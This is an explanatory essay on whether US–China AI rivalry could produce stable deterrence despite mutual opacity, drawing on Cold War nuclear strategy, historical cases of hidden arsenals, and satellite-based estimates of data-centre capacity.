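# Could an AI Arms Race Produce Stable Deterrence When Rivals Cannot Assess Each Other's Capabilities?

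## What is a deterrence equilibrium, and what held the nuclear one together?

Deterrence means preventing an action by making the other side expect that it will fail or do them more harm than good. The standard example is the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each had enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other and neither attacked. Analysts now ask whether a similar standoff could form around artificial intelligence (AI), with the United States and China as the main rivals.

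The comparison depends on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. People who want the United States to build it first expect it to bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one state impose its will on all rivals. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race towards AI as generally capable as humans. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring such an advantage, but concludes that this is a reason not to race. It argues that if superintelligence could disable a nuclear arsenal, a nuclear-armed rival would have grounds to attack the data centres and chip plants used to build it before it is finished.

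During the Cold War, each superpower could count at least some of the other's bombers and missile sites, though not always accurately. AI capabilities are harder to assess. Opacity, a rival's inability to assess a state's capabilities, can come from deliberate secrecy or from the difficulty of measuring them. It might make states cautious, or it might push them to race, sabotage or attack. Judging which is more likely requires understanding what the nuclear balance depended on.

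### The vocabulary of stability

In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own. In a deterrence equilibrium, each side holds back because it believes the other's response would leave it worse off if it acted. Because deterrence depends on what each side believes, a bluff can succeed, and a working arsenal can fail to deter a government that thinks it has found a way around it.

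A first strike opens a nuclear war, usually with an attack on the other side's weapons. A second strike is retaliation with the weapons that survive. A state has a second-strike capability if it could still retaliate after a surprise attack. When each side has a second-strike capability large enough to destroy the other, strategists call the situation mutual assured destruction (MAD).

In the 1950s many commentators assumed that deterrence only required both sides to have bombs. The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that even with ten thousand missiles, the Soviet Union would be insane to attack an America with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a RAND Corporation paper, Wohlstetter (1958) calculated that each of those bombers would have about one chance in a million of surviving such an attack, even in widely separated, heavily built shelters.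 The United States would have almost no chance of retaliating, so its bombs would not deter an attack.

Two kinds of stability follow from this, and a balance can have one without the other. A balance has crisis stability when neither side has a strong incentive to strike first in a confrontation, and arms-race stability when neither has a strong incentive to build more or better weapons.

### Strike or wait

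Thomas Schelling, an economist and a leading theorist of nuclear strategy, started from an armed homeowner who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published 1960) turns the scene into a table of payoffs. Each cell below lists A's payoff first and B's second.

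| Forces that a first strike can destroy | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| **A strikes** | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Peace is the best outcome for both. If A is sure that B will wait, A gets 1 by waiting and only 0.5 by striking, so it waits. If A is sure that B will strike, A gets −0.5 by waiting and 0 by striking, so it strikes. The table therefore has two equilibria, a peaceful one in which both wait and a disastrous one in which both strike, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in Rousseau about hunters who will eat well if they cooperate, but who each have to trust the others to stay at their posts. Jervis uses the story in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* to explain why states that would all be content with the status quo can still end up in conflict.

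Let q be A's estimate of the probability that B will strike. Waiting is worth (1 − q) × 1 + q × (−0.5), or 1 − 1.5q. Striking is worth (1 − q) × 0.5 + q × 0, or 0.5 − 0.5q. Waiting is therefore better as long as q is below one half. If the payoff for a successful surprise attack rises to 0.9 and the victim's payoff falls to −0.9, the threshold drops to one tenth, and a suspicion just above one in ten is enough to start a war that neither side wants.

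Now suppose each arsenal would survive a first strike. Whoever strikes first suffers devastating retaliation, so the attacker's payoff is perhaps −0.9, barely better than the victim's −1.

| Forces that would survive a first strike | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 1, 1 | −1, −0.9 |
| **A strikes** | −0.9, −1 | −1, −1 |

With these illustrative numbers, waiting is better at any level of suspicion short of certainty. A false alarm no longer gives A a reason to fire, and B can do the same arithmetic, so it has less reason to fear that A will. Schelling and Wohlstetter both compare the vulnerable case to a Western gun duel, in which the man who draws first lives. If both men could count on living long enough to shoot back accurately, neither would gain by drawing first.

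Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, gave the tipping point a name. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, calls it the critical risk: the probability of an enemy attack at which a government would be indifferent between waiting and striking. His formula is

critical risk = (value of peace − value of striking first) ÷ (value of peace − value of suffering the first blow).

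Ellsberg treats a first strike as worth the same whatever the enemy was about to do, so his thresholds for vulnerable forces are lower than those from Schelling's table, but the same factors raise or lower them. Protected forces such as missile submarines raise the critical risk because they reduce what an attacker can gain, while exposed forces can lower it. Ellsberg's example was a plan to put unprotected medium-range missiles in Europe. Soviet forces could destroy them easily, so they would add little to American retaliation, but they would be quite useful in an American surprise attack. Moscow would have more to fear from waiting, and Washington would have more to gain from going first. The critical risk would therefore fall for both sides, and missiles meant to strengthen deterrence would weaken it.

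Schelling also asked whether each side's fear of attack could increase the other's until one of them attacked. In his model, fear does not build up gradually in this way. Each side has a fixed chance of attacking by accident or out of irrationality, and neither attacks deliberately until that chance passes a threshold. When the chance is 20 per cent for each side, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both hold back. At 80 per cent each, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so war is certain. The result depends on Schelling's explicit assumption that both sides know these odds and know that the other knows them. Without it, each must guess what the other guesses about its own guesses, and Schelling saw no way to carry that regress through. AI rivals would face the same problem.

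Arms-race stability needs a different calculation, and Schelling's again surprised people who favoured disarmament by finding larger arsenals more stable. Suppose a state needs 100 surviving missiles to deter, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one on the ground. To leave fewer than 100, an attacker needs slightly more than 200 missiles against a force of 200, more than 800 against 400, and more than 2,400 against 800. A rival facing a large arsenal would therefore have to hide or build an enormous surplus to undermine deterrence. Schelling called the example too simplified to be a strong argument for arms races, but it does show that a balance can tolerate secrecy only if its margin is so wide that a hidden advantage of ordinary size makes no difference.

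### The conditions for MAD

The early writers all agree that deterrence depends on the retaliatory force surviving an attack, which takes more than hardened shelters. Wohlstetter lists six requirements. The force has to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to fire, reach enemy territory, get through the defences, and destroy its target in spite of shelters. If it fails at any one of these, it cannot retaliate effectively. Submarines, for example, were very likely to survive but hard to send orders to. Three decades later, the two superpowers gave priority to highly survivable systems in a joint statement of June 1990, which Katzke and Futerman call the only formal agreement on strategic stability to date.

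Submarines also show that secrecy can support stability. Schelling hoped that neither side would learn to find the other's submarines, though he accepted that both navies had to keep looking. But hiding their locations was stabilizing only if each government knew that the other's submarines existed and what their missiles could do. A state that hides the capability itself gets no such benefit, because a threat cannot deter rivals who don't know about it.

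The damage from retaliation must also far exceed any possible gain from attacking. Schelling compared the balance to the old practice of exchanging hostages, with whole populations as the hostages. Wohlstetter was less sure that the threatened damage would always be large enough. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing more than 20 million people in the Second World War, and that a surprise attack might leave so little of the American force that its retaliation would do less damage than that war had. He added that a government also weighs the risks of not attacking. If waiting seemed certain to bring ruin, through defeat elsewhere or revolt at home, a first strike could be the smaller risk.

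That remark applies to AI because a government might believe that peace meant watching a rival reach superintelligence first. In the table for vulnerable forces, peace is worth 1, but such a government might value it at only 0.4. Striking, at 0.5, would then be better even if the government had no fear of being attacked. This is the reasoning behind preventive war, which is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, whereas a preemptive attack answers one believed to be imminent.

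Slow technical change is often listed as a condition for stable deterrence, since a safe force must stay safe long enough for governments to rely on it. The 1950s hardly met this condition. Wohlstetter complained that the technology was changing with fantastic speed, and secrecy made the change harder to track. He gave the example of the British physicist P. M. S. Blackett, who wrote in 1956 that it seemed unlikely that anyone could make a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile. The advance had already been made in secret, which invalidated Blackett's calculations. Nuclear deterrence lasted through this period, but Wohlstetter thought maintaining it would take constant work, and he expected moments in the 1960s when the United States might lack the power to deter.

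To retaliate, a state needs to know who attacked it. Schelling mentions in passing that uncertainty about who launched an attack complicates the whole game of mutual suspicion. This was mostly a side issue for missiles, but it is a central one for intrusions into computer networks.

The number of players also matters. Wohlstetter worried that as more governments acquired their own nuclear weapons, each would decide for itself when war was justified. AI seems to involve more actors than the early nuclear age did. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point stresses the leading role of private companies and the spread of openly released models. But Katzke and Futerman expect that only a few well-resourced states will be able to afford a first superintelligence project. Both can be right, since many actors may use advanced AI while very few can build the most advanced kind.

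Deterrence requires reliable communication both within governments and between them. Within a government, orders must get through, and a failure to receive one must not start a war. Wohlstetter praised the American rule that bombers sent up on a warning turned back unless they received a specific order to continue, because under the opposite rule one broken radio could start a war. Between governments, each side needs a way to show that it is not about to attack. Schelling thought this could matter more than keeping secrets, and he even suggested that a country might prefer not to have some military capabilities.

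### Did nuclear weapons keep the peace?

The main evidence that any of this worked is that the superpowers never fought each other, and scholars disagree about why. Mueller argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, part of a 1988 exchange in *International Security*, that the peace would probably have held without the bomb. He reasoned that both powers remembered the Second World War and were largely content with what they had won in it, that Soviet ideology favored subversion and revolution over large wars, and that everyone believed a small war could grow. He put particular weight on American industry, which had sent the Soviet Union 409,526 trucks during the war. Even after seizing Western Europe, Stalin would have faced an enemy he could neither reach nor outproduce, as Japan did after Pearl Harbor. Mueller thought nuclear weapons made this prospect more terrifying in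 much the same way that a fall from the fiftieth floor is more terrifying than one from the fifth.

Jervis replied in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* that conventional wars have winners. Germany in 1939–40 and Israel in 1967 won quickly, and over enough decades some government would have persuaded itself that it could do the same. A nuclear war could ruin both sides within days or hours, too fast for the loser to negotiate its way out. Jervis also cites a third explanation, from the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who attributed the peace to the division of the world between two great powers and later gave more of the credit to nuclear weapons.

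No evidence can settle this disagreement, because there was only one Cold War. Jervis has the stronger argument on one point: Mueller's causes make war unattractive, but they still leave room for leaders to hope for victory without heavy losses. Mueller's list is more worrying for AI, though, because if the peace depended even partly on two satisfied powers, it will be harder to repeat between rivals who both expect AI to decide who leads the next century.

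Fear of war did not end competition either. According to Avey (2023), theorists of the "nuclear revolution" reasoned in the late Cold War that if victory was impossible, security should become plentiful and arms racing should fade. Yet Jervis quotes a secret 1972 White House memorandum that defined sufficient forces as those that would leave the United States in discernibly better shape than the Soviet Union after a nuclear war. He thought this standard made little political sense, but officials kept building forces to meet it. He also discusses the "stability-instability paradox", the suspicion that a firm nuclear stalemate makes lesser violence safer. Soviet and Chinese troops skirmished on their border although both countries had the bomb, and Syria attacked Israel in 1973.

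### What AI rivals can hide, and what might restrain them

A state can hide its present capability, its rate of progress or its intentions. Present capability means what its systems can do today, including unreleased frontier models (the most capable in existence at a given time). A rival that misjudges this may attack a stronger opponent or yield to a weaker one. If the rate of progress is hidden, a rival may misjudge whether it still has time to wait. If intentions are hidden, a rival cannot be sure how bad it would be to lose. Wohlstetter observed that even the best reconnaissance aircraft cannot photograph intentions from 40,000 feet, and inspecting hardware cannot fully reveal them either.

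A nuclear test leaves physical evidence that rivals can detect. In 1949, American and British aircraft fitted with paper filters picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet test, though some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe it had happened. The Modern War Institute essay argues that superintelligence will probably leave no comparable evidence, and that either side is unlikely to know when the threshold has been crossed.

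The question is whether two AI rivals would each prefer to hold back when they have to guess at each other's capability, pace and intentions. Holding back can mean not attacking or not racing, and the two need separate answers. On racing, writers disagree about which game the rivals are playing. Katzke and Futerman see a "trust dilemma" with the same structure as Schelling's table, in which states prefer mutual restraint and race only if they expect others to. Kluth's 2026 newspaper commentary, *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, likens the present race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, and recommends the stag hunt as a game the two powers could choose instead. The difference matters because reliable proof that the rival has stopped is reason enough to stop in a stag hunt, whereas in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma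 a state with that proof still does better by racing, so restraint requires penalties or repeated dealings.

Four things might restrain AI rivals. One is fear of retaliation. A state may decline to attack, or to exploit a lead in AI, because the victim could still answer with nuclear or other weapons. Deterrence worked this way in the Cold War, and it will last only as long as those weapons can survive an attack and reach their targets despite advances in AI.

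Deterrence can also come from fear of sabotage, where a builder holds back from a bid for dominance because it expects rivals to wreck the project before it succeeds. The Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) proposal would use the threat of sabotage to maintain a lasting standoff.

Rivals may also fear a disaster that would harm them both, above all losing human control of a superintelligent system. Katzke and Futerman argue that any system strong enough to defeat a superpower's military would also endanger the state that built it.

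Finally, a state may be deterred by fear of unknown strength, the suspicion that a secretive rival may be far more capable than it looks. Wohlstetter warned against relying on this fear, since an attacker may know much more than the defender. He recalled that on 3 December 1941, four days before Pearl Harbor, the British commander in the Far East found "a reassuring state of uncertainty in Japan".

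## Has deterrence worked before when rivals hid their strength?

States have often hidden weapons from their rivals, in one of two ways. A government can conceal the details of a force, such as how many missiles it has, where they are or how fast it could launch them, while everyone accepts that the force exists. It can also conceal the capability itself, so that rivals do not know they face the weapon. Schelling's submarines are an example of the first kind of secrecy, since they were publicly known but hard to find. The five cases here include both kinds, along with one state that had nothing left to hide.

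### The missile gap, 1957–61

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In February 1959 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. American analysts had few ways to check, because foreigners could not visit most of the country and U-2 spy planes had photographed the test ranges but not most of the places where missiles might be deployed. As Bird and Bird recount in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection of histories and declassified documents, agency analysts wrote a paper in June 1959 that accepted Khrushchev's claim as fact.

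The numbers below are American intelligence agencies' February 1960 forecasts of Soviet ICBM launchers, the Air Force's separate figures, and the actual numbers, which analysts worked out later.

| | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed forecast | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force forecast | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| Actual launchers | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |

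The first Soviet ICBM was too cumbersome to deploy widely, so Moscow put four launchers at one site and concentrated on developing smaller missiles. American analysts did not know this, but they had some hints. In August 1959 a panel of missile experts noted that the Soviets had carried out only 15 tests since its last meeting, not the 20 to 30 it had expected, and concluded that they were not running a crash programme. Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's guided missiles branch, estimated from American experience that a large deployment would take up to 500,000 construction workers, but nobody had seen any sign of them. By April 1960 analysts had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the test range.

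None of this settled the argument, because the missiles could always be somewhere the U-2 had not flown. Bird and Bird describe the task as proving a negative, which required full coverage of the possible sites. Until then, analysts filled the gap with assumptions. British intelligence made better ICBM forecasts from much the same raw evidence, though it did badly on medium-range missiles. Bird and Bird note that the highest American figures came from the service that would gain most from a large Soviet threat. Robert McNamara, who became secretary of defence in January 1961, says however in WGBH's television interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that the Air Force misread the data without meaning to mislead anyone.

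Reconnaissance satellites ended most of the dispute. The first fully successful Corona satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. In 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. That September, analysts revised their estimate of the Soviet force to 10 to 25 launchers and predicted 75 to 125 by mid-1963, according to the State Department's text of *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961). The true mid-1963 figure was 91. The Air Force still estimated about 50 launchers in 1961, partly because it thought Moscow's aggressive foreign policy pointed to a substantial missile force, the impression Khrushchev had wanted to create.

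American leaders never doubted that the Soviet Union could hurt them. It had long-range bombers, missile submarines and about 250 to 300 medium-range launchers, most of them within reach of NATO targets in Europe. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, White House aide Carl Kaysen studied how a small surprise attack might destroy the few Soviet forces that could reach the United States. He thought it had a fair chance of success, but a few surviving weapons could still have killed millions of Americans. President Kennedy never ordered the attack. Fear of retaliation may have held Washington back, but that fear did not depend on the disputed number.

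The uncertainty had more effect on the arms race. After the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. By 1967 it had 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers, 656 more on Polaris submarines and about 600 long-range bombers, according to McNamara (1967) in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*. He explained that the United States had to assume the worst plausible case about an enemy's forces and intentions and be able to cope with it. Under that rule, any increase in uncertainty is a reason to build more. McNamara admitted that year that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. But secrecy cannot explain all of the build-up, because it continued long after the September 1961 estimate.

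Khrushchev's bluff did him little good. His 1958 ultimatum over Berlin failed, and he had helped to provoke an American build-up that he could not match. Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, recalled in an interview with WGBH that he and his colleagues had concluded by February or March 1961 that the missile gap was in America's favour. He made this public that October in a speech that Kennedy had approved, and *Time* magazine printed extracts as Gilpatric's *Our Real Strength*. Revealing the true balance ended the danger created by the bluff, but it may have contributed to a new one. A year later Khrushchev was installing medium-range missiles in Cuba, partly, many historians think, as a cheap way to make up for the weakness that Gilpatric had exposed.

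### How missile forces became countable

Satellites could find the missiles of the time because launch complexes were large and took about two years to build. An analyst who missed one on the first pass would probably find it later. By October 1963 the Americans had found 18 Soviet ICBM complexes and judged 105 to 120 launchers ready for use, not counting those at the test range, according to the State Department's text of *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8–63* (1963).

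Mistakes continued, but they were much smaller. In the mid-1960s, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* raised an earlier forecast of 514 to 582 Soviet launchers for fiscal year 1968 to between 600 and 700. Comparing the midpoints, the earlier forecast was about a sixth below the revised one, whereas the forecast for mid-1961 had been at least 35 times too high.

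A photograph of a silo does not show how many warheads the missile inside it carries. McNamara warned Johnson that the United States might not detect Soviet work on multiple warheads until about three years before the Soviets deployed them in significant numbers. Arms treaties reduced this uncertainty. In the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), signed in 1972, the two superpowers promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means" of verification, mainly satellites, or obstruct them through deliberate concealment. The two countries limited launchers because they could count those from space. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which never came into force, went further and counted every missile of a type that had been tested with multiple warheads as if it carried them.

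The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 added regular data exchanges and inspections at missile bases. Its successor, New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Good Authority's *Good to Know* gives the limit on deployed missiles and heavy bombers as 700. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, and the two exchanged data twice a year, according to SAN's *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*. Inspectors at a missile base could choose a missile and count the covered objects on its front end, which let them check the number of warheads without seeing their design. Neither side had to say where its submarines were on patrol, so the treaties made it easier to know the size of a force without making it easier to destroy.

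New START expired on 5 February 2026, but much of its verification had already stopped. The United States and Russia suspended inspections during the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed them, and Russia stopped carrying out the treaty's verification provisions in February 2023, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes Russia's September 2025 offer to observe the limits for another year without verification. President Trump called it a good idea but did not formally accept. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Russia's foreign minister then promised to keep within the limits only as long as the United States did. Washington wants a new treaty that also covers Russia's shorter-range weapons and deals with China's growing arsenal, but China refuses to join disarmament talks at this stage.

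New START's expiry ended the last binding limits on the two arsenals, along with the right to inspect, the data exchanges and the ban on interfering with satellites used for verification. Both countries still have those satellites. In *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China* (2026), an expert told ABC News that US knowledge of Russia's forces would become less and less precise over time. Warhead counts will probably become uncertain first. Liang reports that Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned that Russia could be faster to load extra warheads onto its existing missiles.

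For now, doubts of this size do not threaten either side's ability to retaliate. The Federation of American Scientists quotes an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the limit of 1,550 warheads during parts of 2024, but a small excess would not help it disarm the United States. The doubts are more likely to harm arms-race stability, because planners who follow McNamara's rule will have to allow for warheads they can no longer count.

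### Israel's undeclared arsenal

Israel has never officially said whether it has nuclear weapons. Wilson Center's *Arnan "Sini" Azaryahu* suggests that this policy may go back to a compromise Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion reached in 1962 after his ministers and advisers debated the nuclear programme. By 1966 Israel was moving steadily towards a bomb without its public's knowledge, according to Wilson Center's *The 1967 Six-Day War*. Foreign governments guessed anyway, and in July 1970 the *New York Times* reported that the American government assumed Israel had either the bomb or the parts for one.

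Egypt and Syria still attacked on 6 October 1973. Egypt crossed the Suez Canal and seized territory on the eastern bank, but it never planned to advance deep into the Sinai Peninsula. The political scientist Paul Avey thinks Israel's nuclear weapons help explain this restraint. Egyptian leaders believed that Israel would gain little from using them against a limited attack, he writes in a passage quoted in a War on the Rocks review. In *Tempting Fate*, his study of non-nuclear states that confronted nuclear-armed opponents, Avey concludes that nuclear weapons cast a "definite but limited shadow".

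A Defense Department history gives a simpler reason. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, knew his army could not retake the whole Sinai, so he aimed for a strip of land that his Soviet-supplied anti-aircraft missiles could protect. Both explanations fit the campaign, so we cannot tell from the war how much the bomb contributed. But a widely suspected arsenal did not prevent a large conventional attack.

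Israel's leaders did not know that Egypt's aims were limited. *Israel, Nuclear Weapons and the 1973 Yom Kippur War* (Cohen, 2013) reconstructs a meeting of senior ministers on the second afternoon of the war. According to the minutes, Defence Minister Moshe Dayan said that the Arab armies meant to conquer Israel, and Prime Minister Golda Meir saw no reason they would stop. After the official record ended, Dayan proposed starting to prepare nuclear weapons for a possible demonstration, and Meir overruled him. Cohen thinks that Israel probably had 10 to 20 bombs, stored unassembled, and that arming one could have taken more than half a day.

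The evidence for this exchange is thin because it comes from one man, Arnan Azaryahu, an adviser to one of the ministers. He was 91 when Cohen interviewed him, and some of his other details were wrong. Still, Cohen finds his account better supported than the popular story that Israel armed its weapons to blackmail Washington into sending supplies, which rests on anonymous sources and which two well-placed Israelis publicly denied. William Quandt, a White House official at the time, confirmed that American intelligence had noticed signs of a possible alert of Israel's Jericho missiles, but he did not mention nuclear warheads.

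If Azaryahu's account is right, the danger came more from hidden intentions than from hidden weapons. Egypt tried to convey its limited aims through back channels, but nothing in the minutes suggests that the ministers were reassured. Dayan's idea also shows a weakness of undeclared arsenals. Suspicion that a country has such weapons may discourage an invasion, but a government that wants to give a specific warning in a crisis has to reveal some of what it has hidden.

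### China and the attacker's doubt

China tested its first atomic bomb in 1964, so its rivals knew it had the weapon, but it hid the size of its arsenal and the location of its missiles. For decades it kept only about 20 missiles that could reach most of the United States, and it reportedly dug dummy silos to confuse potential attackers.

The Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang argues in *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013) that this force deterred because no attacker could be confident of destroying all of it. Suppose an attacker knows about 20 missiles and has an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. Its chance of destroying all 20 is only 36 per cent. Even at 99 per cent per missile, it would fail about one time in five. And if China had two more missiles that the attacker didn't know about, a perfect attack on the 20 would still leave two able to fire. Hiding a few missiles can therefore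 deprive an attacker of any confidence in escaping retaliation, even though it adds little to the damage China could do.

Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel studied Chinese military writings and interviewed Chinese experts for *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (2015). They found that China's strategy was to be sure that enough weapons would survive an attack to retaliate, without trying to match American numbers. Wu's account is compatible with theirs, but he thinks China long accepted an arsenal that might not meet that goal. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), he modelled an American first strike and found that China's ability to retaliate was far from assured. If he is right, much of the deterrence came from uncertainty about whether China could retaliate.

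Nobody has attacked China's arsenal, but this is weak evidence of deterrence unless someone seriously considered attacking. The closest call was probably in 1969, when a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. The Soviets did not strike, though few Chinese missiles could then have reached their main cities. Doubt about finding every weapon may have been one reason, but they also had cause to fear Washington's reaction and a long land war with China.

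China seems less willing than it used to be to rely on rivals' doubts about its strength. In 2021 independent researchers found about 300 new missile silos in commercial satellite photographs, and the Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. China may be expanding its arsenal because better American sensors and missile defences have made a small hidden force less safe. The silos are easy to count, but outsiders can't easily tell how many contain missiles or why China wants them. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, says that a Chinese missile test over the Pacific in July 2026 highlighted continuing uncertainty about China's motives. It also names American concern about the build-up as one of the main obstacles to extending New START. Secrecy about numbers may have protected China when its arsenal was small, but now that the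 arsenal is growing, secrecy adds to the pressure on other countries to build more weapons.

### Iraq's missing weapons

After 1991, Iraq hid its lack of chemical and biological weapons. It had used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s, and after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors discovered secret nuclear and biological programmes. Saddam Hussein's government destroyed its remaining chemical and biological weapons that year, but did much of this in secret and without proper records. For the next decade it obstructed inspectors who were looking for weapons that no longer existed.

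After his capture, Saddam told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would respond to his refusal to readmit inspectors. On this reading, he was trying to deter Iran while persuading the United States that he was harmless. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer disputes this in *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), arguing that the regime feared punishment for past lies if it told the whole truth, and that it struggled to make its own officials cooperate with the inspectors. Either account could explain the evasive behaviour, but neither shows whether the ambiguity deterred anyone. Iran did not attack, but it may not have been planning to.

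The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003. American intelligence had judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and the invading troops carried protective suits because their commanders expected to face such weapons. The suspected weapons failed to deter Washington and were its main public reason for going to war. American officials thought they were dangerous enough to justify removing Saddam, but not destructive enough to make the invasion too dangerous. Iraq had let inspectors back in November 2002 and declared that it had no such weapons. The inspectors found no stockpiles, but this did not persuade Washington, just as the empty launch sites had not persuaded the Air Force in 1960. Corona eventually photographed enough of the Soviet Union to settle the missile question, but Iraq had no comparable way to prove that it was hiding nothing.

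### The secret Soviet biological programme

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or possessing such weapons. It then expanded its programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. American officials grew suspicious after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979. The Soviet government blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat. Western governments only began to learn how large the programme was when one of its leading scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

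For most of its life, the programme could hardly deter other governments because they did not know what it could do. Moscow could not reveal the programme without admitting that it had broken the treaty, and it already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. When Britain and the United States learned the truth, they put diplomatic pressure on Moscow to close the programme.

The Soviets also distrusted the Americans. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and destroyed its stocks. Ken Alibek, formerly a senior scientist in the Soviet programme, recalls in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues thought this was a trick and that the Americans had only hidden their work better. The United States had in fact stopped, but it could not prove this to the Soviet Union, which was still cheating.

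### When does deterrence tolerate secrecy?

The cases support the limited conclusion that deterrence can survive secrecy about details as long as the rival believes that a force large enough to retaliate exists. In 1961 the Americans did not know how many ICBMs the Soviets had, but they did not doubt that the Soviet Union could kill millions. China's rivals knew it had the bomb, even though they were unsure how many weapons it had. The biological programme could not deter because it was kept too secret.

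McNamara said in 1967 that deterrence required a real force and a potential aggressor who believed in it. He therefore released information about American strength that he could have kept secret, telling reporters that the Soviets had to be convinced of it, according to The Press' *U.S. Nuclear Power* (1967). Iraq shows that believing the weapons exist does not deter a rival who thinks they are too weak to stop it. Suspicion of such weapons may even invite an attack to remove them.

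A force can also deter some actions but not others. Israel's bomb may have discouraged an attempt to conquer the country, but it did not prevent the 1973 war. The Modern War Institute essay suggests that lasting uncertainty about the nuclear balance could encourage arms racing and more aggressive spying while weakening the incentive to strike first. The missile gap fits this prediction, since it led to both the build-up and the spying, including U-2 flights that violated Soviet airspace.

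For AI, the rule suggests that a secret frontier model would deter nobody until a rival learned of it. Even then, the rival would have to believe the model could make an attack fail or do the attacker too much harm. If the model seemed dangerous but unable to do either, its owner could be attacked, as Iraq was.

Five cases cannot establish the rule firmly. Historians chose them knowing how they ended, and it is circular to call a force sufficient because nobody attacked it. The missile gap is the case least affected by hindsight, since estimates written at the time show what American officials believed before anyone knew the outcome. The restraint in 1973 and in the Chinese case has other plausible explanations. Most of the cases also involve nuclear weapons, and one surviving nuclear weapon can destroy a city. Where the threatened damage is smaller, doubt about whether anything would survive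 may deter an attacker much less.

The weapons in these cases also changed slowly. American analysts badly misjudged Soviet missiles for about four years, but they had time to correct the mistake because the Soviets needed two years to build a launch complex. In AI, American shock at the cheap, capable models from the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how easily a government can misjudge a rival's progress. Perry World House argues that the speed of AI research matters less than how fast armed forces can absorb it, which takes years. That is reassuring about weapons that soldiers must learn to use, but less so about a system that could do serious damage from inside its developers' data centre, because a rival might have no slow deployment to watch.

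## How much can rivals find out about each other's AI?

During the Cold War, American analysts judged Soviet strength by counting launch sites. The nearest equivalent in AI is the data centre, a building full of specialised chips where developers train and run their models. Outsiders can find these buildings, estimate their power capacity and make a reasonable guess at the chips inside. They can also test any model a rival publishes. But they can see very little of a rival's new algorithms, unreleased models or weapons software, any of which could put that rival ahead.

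### What satellites can see

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates the computing capacity available to train and run models at the world's largest AI sites. Its *Methodology* explains how analysts make these estimates from photographs. AI chips give off so much heat that most sites have cooling equipment outside, on the roof or around the walls. The analysts count the cooling units and their fans, then use the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to estimate how much heat the units can remove. From this they work out how much electrical power is available to the computers, and how many of the chips the owner was probably installing at the time it could run.

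At a Google site in Nebraska, seven cooling towers, each with two large fans, implied 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling, almost exactly what a permit stated. Epoch AI expects about 80 per cent of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, but it has made bigger mistakes. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, its analysts mistook one kind of cooler for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

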